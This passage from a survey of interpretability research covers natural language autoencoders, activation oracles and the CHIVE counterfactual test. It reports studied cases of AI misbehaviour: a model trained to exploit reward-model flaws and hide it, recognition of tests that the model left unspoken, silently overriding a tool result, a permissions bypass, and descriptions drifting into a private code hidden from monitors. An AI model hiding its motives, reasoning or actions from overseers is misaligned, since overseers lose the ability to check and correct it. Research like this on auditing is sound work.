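In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report, but it gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average, about as often as when both models had been trained on the facts (24%). Some of those answers were correct by chance, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible values, but the verbalizer was clearly using information that did not come from the target.

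Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracle had no access to the biographies, and the target's prompt contained only a name. The oracle gave the right detail about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% before training, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A verbalizer can therefore report information that only the target has, but not reliably. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles on topics that Chinese models censor, and the answers again came mostly from the oracle's own knowledge.

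### A round trip through English

Most of this training requires researchers to already know an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answer with a test that can be run on any activation, which checks whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone.

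Both models start from copies of the target. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) is a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the passages and produces a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. Training tries to minimise

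$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation, scaled to length one, $z$ is a description the verbalizer wrote of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

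Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error was 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activation from the description. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a string of sampled words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning instead. The reward for each description is the negative of its reconstruction error, and training makes high-reward descriptions more likely.

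Starting both models as plain copies failed because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore added a first stage, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read truncated texts and list the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cutoff. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

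The loss does not require the descriptions to be in English, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. The summaries give the verbalizer a readable style at the start, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty keeps its word choices close to those it made after the first stage. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered descriptions, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens, so the verbalizer could not copy out the many input texts that were longer.

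This is reassuring about the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, but they think enough further training would probably produce a private code. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes models that passed a reconstruction test using such a code.

The first stage also strongly influences what the descriptions contain. Claude wrote its summaries from the text without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might represent. Zhang and Turner changed those guesses in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. An NLA whose first stage used entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it wrote were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the text plausibly describes the activation.

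### From a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". They ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and its description mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The description also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text.

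To test whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

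The push uses only the direction of $\Delta$, and its length is $\alpha$ times the length of the activation $h$. For example, if $h$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, $\Delta$ = (0.3, −0.4) and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the push is 2.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.5, −2), and the new activation is (4.5, 2).

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

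So a direction built from the description can change the rhyme. But the edit contained the word "mouse", and steering with that direction might have made the word more likely in any context. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

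Their other experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit named no answer. They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the model reacts to the steering much as it would to a prompt with a penalty for even numbers. That reading seems safer, because the experiment shows that the state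 affects the choice, but not whether "belief" is the right word for it.

### Tracing a Russian reply to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the first plausible clue in the message, the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

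This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" first language. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, because a model could only predict such replies by working out the prompt's original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is the most convincing use of an NLA so far, because the description led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. An activation oracle might have missed it, because someone would first have had to think to ask about Russian. A question can also lead an oracle to make something up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by up to ten points in either direction.

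The researchers also used an NLA to study how Opus 4.6 handled an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the model's tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and had gone back to that figure. An attribution graph confirmed that features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem. The graph takes much more work to produce, so it makes sense to use the NLA to decide where to look.

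### Useful descriptions full of invented details

The NLA made other errors like the white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the input text, and claims about theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right, but its description included a source that wasn't in the passage. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This ought to discourage false claims as training goes on, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

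Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in three roles and gave it different information in each:

- The *utility judge* sees only the description and answers questions about the original text or about what the target did next.
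- The *source-support judge* sees the description and the text up to that point. It splits the description into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The *writing judge* sees only the description and counts defects such as unclear wording, repetition and self-contradiction.

They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Using only the descriptions, the utility judge correctly answered 79.4% to 85.7% of classification questions about features such as topic, sentiment and tense. It also picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. But 76.3% to 92.6% of the assertions in the same descriptions were unsupported or contradicted.

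Both results can be true because a description with a false detail may still convey what the text is about. One text gave the real name of a man whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The description gave several different names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell from it that the text was about somebody's real name.

A harder test shows a drawback of this. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question "Who lent the book?" Without a description, the judge could only guess, giving the right answer a probability of 50%. Late in training, the description of the right text raised this to between about 68% and 82%, while the description of the other text lowered it to between about 8% and 20% (geometric averages, for three models). The descriptions had become more specific, and a mismatched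 one misled the judge more than a matched one helped it. A person who already has the conversation may not gain anything from the description, and *Would this change your answer?* found that NLAs did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour.

The support figures may also understate the accuracy of NLAs, because the judge compares claims with the text, whereas an NLA is supposed to describe the activation. The judge skips claims about hidden computation and predictions of what comes next, but it would probably have counted a statement that the user is a Russian speaker as unsupported, and that was the informative part in the case above. Still, this can hardly explain why three quarters of all assertions were unsupported, and it doesn't explain the invented names.

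When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat. The correlation between FVE and an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. These results show that training on reconstruction didn't prevent confabulation, but they don't prove that better reconstruction causes more of it, because two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

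### True information that earns no reward

Reconstruction can also fail to reward an informative description. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the real one is (1, 0), the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities.

The reconstructor has to return a single activation of length one. Without the description it might return (1, 0), and its squared error against the four candidates would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. With the description only the first two candidates remain, with errors of 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. Any other choice gives the same result. In general, the lowest average error is

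$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with description $z$. The two horizontal activations cancel out, as all four do, so $\mu$ is zero either way and "horizontal" earns nothing.

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

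Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the reconstructor has to recover the signal it obscures. Suppose the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal and the blurred copy, divided by $a$, is (0.55, 0.5), which is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the description, the best estimate is a compromise near (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the description "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out (0, 1), and its best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0), which reduces the error to 0.01, so the description now earns a reward.

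A single noise level gives a weak signal. With very little noise the blurred copy gives the activation away, and with almost nothing but noise the task turns back into ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

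where $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the noise the reconstructor estimates. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the activation, since the blurred copy is known. In the example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, which is the information gained by halving the number of equally likely candidates.

The table compares the two rewards on three open models, and includes Anthropic's released NLAs where they exist.

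| Model and training | Classification accuracy | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Released by Anthropic | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Reconstruction, retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | | | |
| Released by Anthropic | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Reconstruction, retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
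| Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| **Apertus-v1.5-8B** | | | |
| Reconstruction, retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept the accuracy and reduced confabulation on all three models. The four-direction argument doesn't really predict this, because it explains why true information can go unrewarded, not why a verbalizer invents names. Flow-NLA's reward never compares a description with the text either. Even in the best result in the table, about six in ten assertions are unsupported.

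### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving little weight to individual claims. They trust a specific claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true in their tests. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), adds that the company tries to confirm a finding with an independent method before fully trusting it. This advice fits the evidence, but repetition is a weaker check than it looks because the same verbalizer wrote every description and may repeat its mistakes.

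Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed". A description has to identify an activation for it to be rebuilt, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a description that places an activation among words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would not worsen the reconstruction, and a false account of the activation's purpose would work just as well if its wording led to the same reconstruction. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, "not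 that the descriptions are good".

Anthropic most wants the method to reveal the model's own thinking, but claims about that are much harder to check than claims about the input, which can be compared with the input itself. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 declined a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. In one transcript, it wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Descriptions also indicated that the model recognised a test on 26% of a standard set of coding problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

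Nobody can directly observe whether the model "suspected" anything, so the researchers relied on indirect tests. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of descriptions reporting suspicion. Steering the model towards representing a test raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow some real difference inside the model. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way.

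Anthropic's auditing test also raises Li and colleagues' question about the verbalizer's own knowledge. The researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training included fake documents about those flaws. An AI auditor with an NLA, but no access to the training data, identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named an invented Oxford study from the documents. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model and so had learned from the same documents, which means the name could have come from its own memory and not from the activation. The difference hardly matters for an audit, because either source reveals something true about the model, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants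 to know what produced a particular answer.

Tasks with a known solution avoid some of these difficulties. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled the model, or that the model made something up without saying so. It also extended NLAs to draw on several layers and tokens at once, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims, which improved the results. Performance rose on every task early in training but later fell on some, so the NLA that has trained longest is not necessarily the best for finding out why a model gave an answer.

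## CHIVE: testing whether readings of internals help predict behaviour

Researchers can't directly check whether an explanation of an ordinary chatbot answer is correct, because they don't know the true reason for the answer. But an explanation usually implies something about how the chatbot would respond to a different input, and researchers can test that. This is the idea behind *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, if a chatbot recommended a savings account because it classified the user as a pensioner, changing the clues to the user's age should change the recommendation.

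### Predicting the answer to a different question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this measure to written explanations. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was factually correct but gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

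To score an explanation, they have a language model write related questions and ask people to infer from the explanation what the chatbot will answer. They drop the questions on which the explanation has no bearing. If $C^*$ is the set of those that remain,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

where $h(x')$ is the person's prediction for question $x'$ and $o_{x'}$ is the chatbot's actual answer. If an explanation bears on six questions out of ten and the person predicts five of the six answers correctly, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83. An explanation could score well by covering very little, so a second measure, *generality*, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not consume meat" has a higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork".

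On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Those written before the answer did not do much better than those written after it, and precision was unrelated to plausibility.

The 80% is hard to interpret alone, because someone who knows the original question and answer may predict well without any explanation. Later studies therefore have the predictor $P$ guess twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two guesses as

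$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\mathrm{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ the model's answer, $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ the changed input and $e$ the explanation. If the first guesses are right 78% of the time and the second 80%, the explanation deserves credit for only two points.

### From an odd answer to a tested claim

*Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method that, unlike a hint test, looks for causes nobody planted.

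The pipeline starts by running a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collecting 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour. This question stays fixed, so every later count measures the same thing. Opus then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 count the behaviour again. After 10 to 15 experiments, Opus writes an explanation. Finally, Opus scores how well the experiments support that explanation, and the pipeline keeps explanations that average at least 8 out of 10. One investigation costs about $1.90.

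In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns

$$\lfloor r \times \mathrm{max} \rfloor + \mathrm{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly and then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

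The other experiments show what else the investigator considered.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| They become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| They become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
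| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

Two names that suggest the ends of a range evidently misled Gemma, and neither had much effect without the other. But the table also shows a weakness in the investigator's report. The investigator rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the rate of the mistake. The researchers expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they test tools only against the measured rates.

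They turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the edit moved it by at most 15, and discard claims in between. Renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. A claim about removing the rest of the script (about 7 points) would be false, and one about the request to find bugs (about 43 points) would be discarded.

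The wide gap between the thresholds guards against chance. If the real rate of a behaviour is one half, the rate measured from 30 responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A change of 15 points could therefore easily be due to chance, while a change of 50 almost certainly isn't.

The false claims are plausible, because the investigator chose to test each one. Model judges then removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result failed to repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a second target, Qwen3-8B.

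### Three tools and no improvement

The researchers gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, each claim and the conversation, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. One version had only the conversation to go on, while the others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. An activation oracle answered questions about a stretch of text. An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, and an SAE listed the 15 strongest features, with their labels, at each of up to 32 tokens.

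The score is the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used for people's confidence estimates, where guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for claims about Gemma, including a repeat with predictors from two other companies:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
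| SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, the tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three on NLAs, so they had good reason to get the best out of the tools. They varied the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. On short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. None of this helped, and neither did going back to the claims they had filtered out.

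The target models' own written explanations did no better. Five predictors of different strengths, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, gained nothing from reading them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that frontier models' explanations did help an observer predict the models' behaviour in seven domains. The CHIVE researchers point out that those models were explaining how they had classified table-like data. An explanation that names the deciding column probably covers most of the changes anyone would think to make to the data, whereas one odd sentence in a long conversation could have many causes.

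### Cause and effect without the link

The predictors did use the tools' output. Access to a tool changed Opus's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, but the changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

To find out why, the researchers examined the NLA's output for 479 true claims about Gemma. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the odd behaviour. But a model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). This rose to 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen.

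Vaguer clues were more common. A second judge found at least one for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. The clues alone predicted which claims were true with a score of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a predictor given the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript raised that score by only 0.001, so most of what they revealed was already visible in the conversation.

Because the descriptions contained so little about causes, the predictor often assumed that a factor they didn't mention had no influence. This was sometimes correct. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't,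 so the predictor correctly concluded that the addition would have no effect.

The same reasoning failed on a tabloid headline, "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", for which Gemma had written a story about the actor's secret charity work. When "Crew" was replaced with "Fans", the story no longer mentioned charity. The NLA's description of the activation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor treated the word as irrelevant. Across all the Gemma claims, the NLA lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

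The way NLAs are trained may explain why their text leaves out the link between an influence and the answer. jaisood's blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* compared two ways of telling whether an influence had changed a model's answer. On one dataset, a linear probe scored 0.765 and the NLA's text scored 0.577. Adding a sentence to the text saying that the influence had changed the answer helped the reconstructor no more than adding one saying that it had not. Training may therefore never reward the verbalizer for reporting the link, even where the activation contains it.

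### Why the tools did better on implanted behaviours

The CHIVE researchers chose these three tools because all of them had done well in *auditing games*, in which an auditor tries to discover a secret or a bad habit that experimenters have trained into a model. In the activation oracle experiments, a good way to find the secret word was to read the activations just before the model replied and look for a concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation. CHIVE has no such hidden concept to find, since the cause of each behaviour is somewhere in the prompt, which the predictor has already read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar point formally. By its definition, a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on facts that the activations reveal and the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in training.

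Even on implanted behaviours, results are more mixed than the CHIVE paper's phrase "clear uplift" suggests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI auditor tried to identify each behaviour with ordinary chat alone or with an additional tool. Five tools that read or steer the model's internals raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. When the training against confessing was stronger, these tools made the auditor slightly worse. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, without using the target's internals, and raised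 success from 35.5% to 58.0% overall.

SAEs helped little on average, though they sometimes gave the auditor a decisive clue. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. In other cases the auditor had the evidence and didn't use it. A model that cheated on programming tests had active features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the auditor kept asking it general questions about coding. Some of the failure in CHIVE could also have happened because the reader missed usable evidence, and a better reader might get more from the same output.

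Implanted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted seven training methods so that each produced the quirk about equally often, but an activation oracle's success at revealing it still varied greatly between methods. Models were often harder to read when the quirk was in their original training data, which is closer to how a real bad habit might arise, than when the researchers added it afterwards. Models that learned the quirk from the answers of a model that already had it were generally harder still to read. The models had only about a billion parameters, but the result makes it risky to assume that success in an auditing game will carry over to ordinary behaviour.

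### When the predictor doesn't need the explanation

Another worry is that CHIVE's predictors are language models, which may know so much about the task that an explanation hardly affects their guesses. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had language models predict the output of a text classifier, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. They balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the texts. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5.

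Given only a task description and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a predictor that matched all the classifier's correct answers would have to match at least 40% of its errors to reach 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one comparison, one method's concept for "dentist" was a sensible list beginning "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other's was a list about scholarship and professors, but the average score was 0.712 with both.

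An earlier remedy hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the predictor would have to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues exploited this by writing "explanations" that only named the hidden category, for instance by connecting Class_0 with "surgeon". These scored higher than every real method, even though they reveal nothing about how the classifier works. The researchers recommend including such a leak as a comparison, testing more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the predictor can't easily solve without the explanation.

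CHIVE avoids part of this problem. It subtracts what the predictor can do with the transcript alone, and the predictor has to judge whether an edit changes the behaviour, a question with no textbook answer. Poché and colleagues also tested only predictors with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, which are much weaker than Opus 4.8. Still, a reader who can already predict well has less to gain from an explanation, and CHIVE had no human readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the two-guess test with people and model judges. A similar comparison would show whether an NLA's description is more useful to people who are worse than Opus at inferring the cause from the conversation.

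### What an edited prompt can't settle

The researchers allowed the predictors to read activations but not to change them. Predictors who edited the prompt would have been running the experiment whose result they had to predict, and steering or patching would have come close to that. The restriction keeps the test fair but excludes the methods that give the strongest evidence about causes. The researchers also didn't test attribution graphs, which do record influences between features. They acknowledge that activations may not contain the link, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or circuits.

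Anyone able to run CHIVE's experiments has no need to predict their results, but the researchers defend the test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check. In a comment under the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of them gives the example of a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Making the scenario more realistic would check this, but it is very hard to build a convincing situation in which a model could kill somebody. The researcher expects readings of internals to be most useful in cases like this, and accepts that CHIVE favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs. The researcher had still thought that tools for reading internals might help, and came away less confident in them.

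One of the CHIVE cases shows why that hope was reasonable. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool could have drawn attention to the show's position. But a reader of the post suggested that many of these behaviours may be simple habits from the training data, for example if lists of shows usually begin with the best one. There may then be little thinking for a tool to detect.

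Besides predicting the effect of an edit, an explanation from an NLA can suggest a cause that nobody had considered. This seemed to happen when Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA correctly suggested that the model had been trained on translated prompts with untranslated replies. To test how surprising that discovery was, the CHIVE researchers described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 listed the correct cause among its first three in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. A good guesser might therefore have found the cause without access to the activations, although the researchers knew the answer when they wrote the description, which could have made the guess easier.

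Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, its published reports on testing new models. One card reported that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The blog post for *Would this change your answer?* notes that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, the kind of claim the tools failed to help with. It advises treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and reporting what a reader could have inferred from the transcript alone.

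### Reproducing activations or reproducing behaviour

NLAs and SAEs learn by rebuilding activations, on the assumption that a good copy preserves what matters for behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested a related assumption. The researchers asked two open models whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong, and in half the prompts the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." They took a finished response, ran it through the model after each version of the prompt, and compared the probabilities the model gave to every next word. Because the response is the same both times, any difference comes from the user's remark.

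Next they trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model would behave as if the remark had been added or removed. One version learned to reproduce the activations from the other prompt, and another learned to reproduce the model's output probabilities. They scored both by

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the output probabilities under the two prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance left after the edit. A perfect edit scores 1, and an edit that makes matters worse has a negative score.

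The first version copied activations more accurately than the version trained on output, but it was worse at copying behaviour. On a DeepSeek model it recovered 20.4% of the difference in output, compared with 47.8% for the version trained on output. On Gemma-4-E4B its score was negative. An edit can evidently reproduce most of an activation but miss the part that affects the answer. This is a reason to doubt that better reconstruction alone would make NLA descriptions more useful in a test like CHIVE, although the experiment didn't involve an NLA or a reader making predictions.

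Im and colleagues also present their work as a reply to CHIVE, because they find information in the activations that the written reasoning leaves out. In 500 responses to prompts with the remark, Gemma explicitly acknowledged it in only 4, and the DeepSeek model in 113. Yet the remark lowered Gemma's accuracy by 3.6 points and the DeepSeek model's by 9.8. Much of its influence passed through the activations at the question itself and at tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Copying those activations from one run to the other recovered 16.2% of the difference in output for Gemma and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model, well above the effect of copying the same number of randomly chosen activations.

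CHIVE's tools couldn't provide this kind of causal evidence. But getting it required running the model on both versions of the prompt, so the researchers had to suspect a particular sentence before they could trace its effect.

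## Training models to explain their own behaviour

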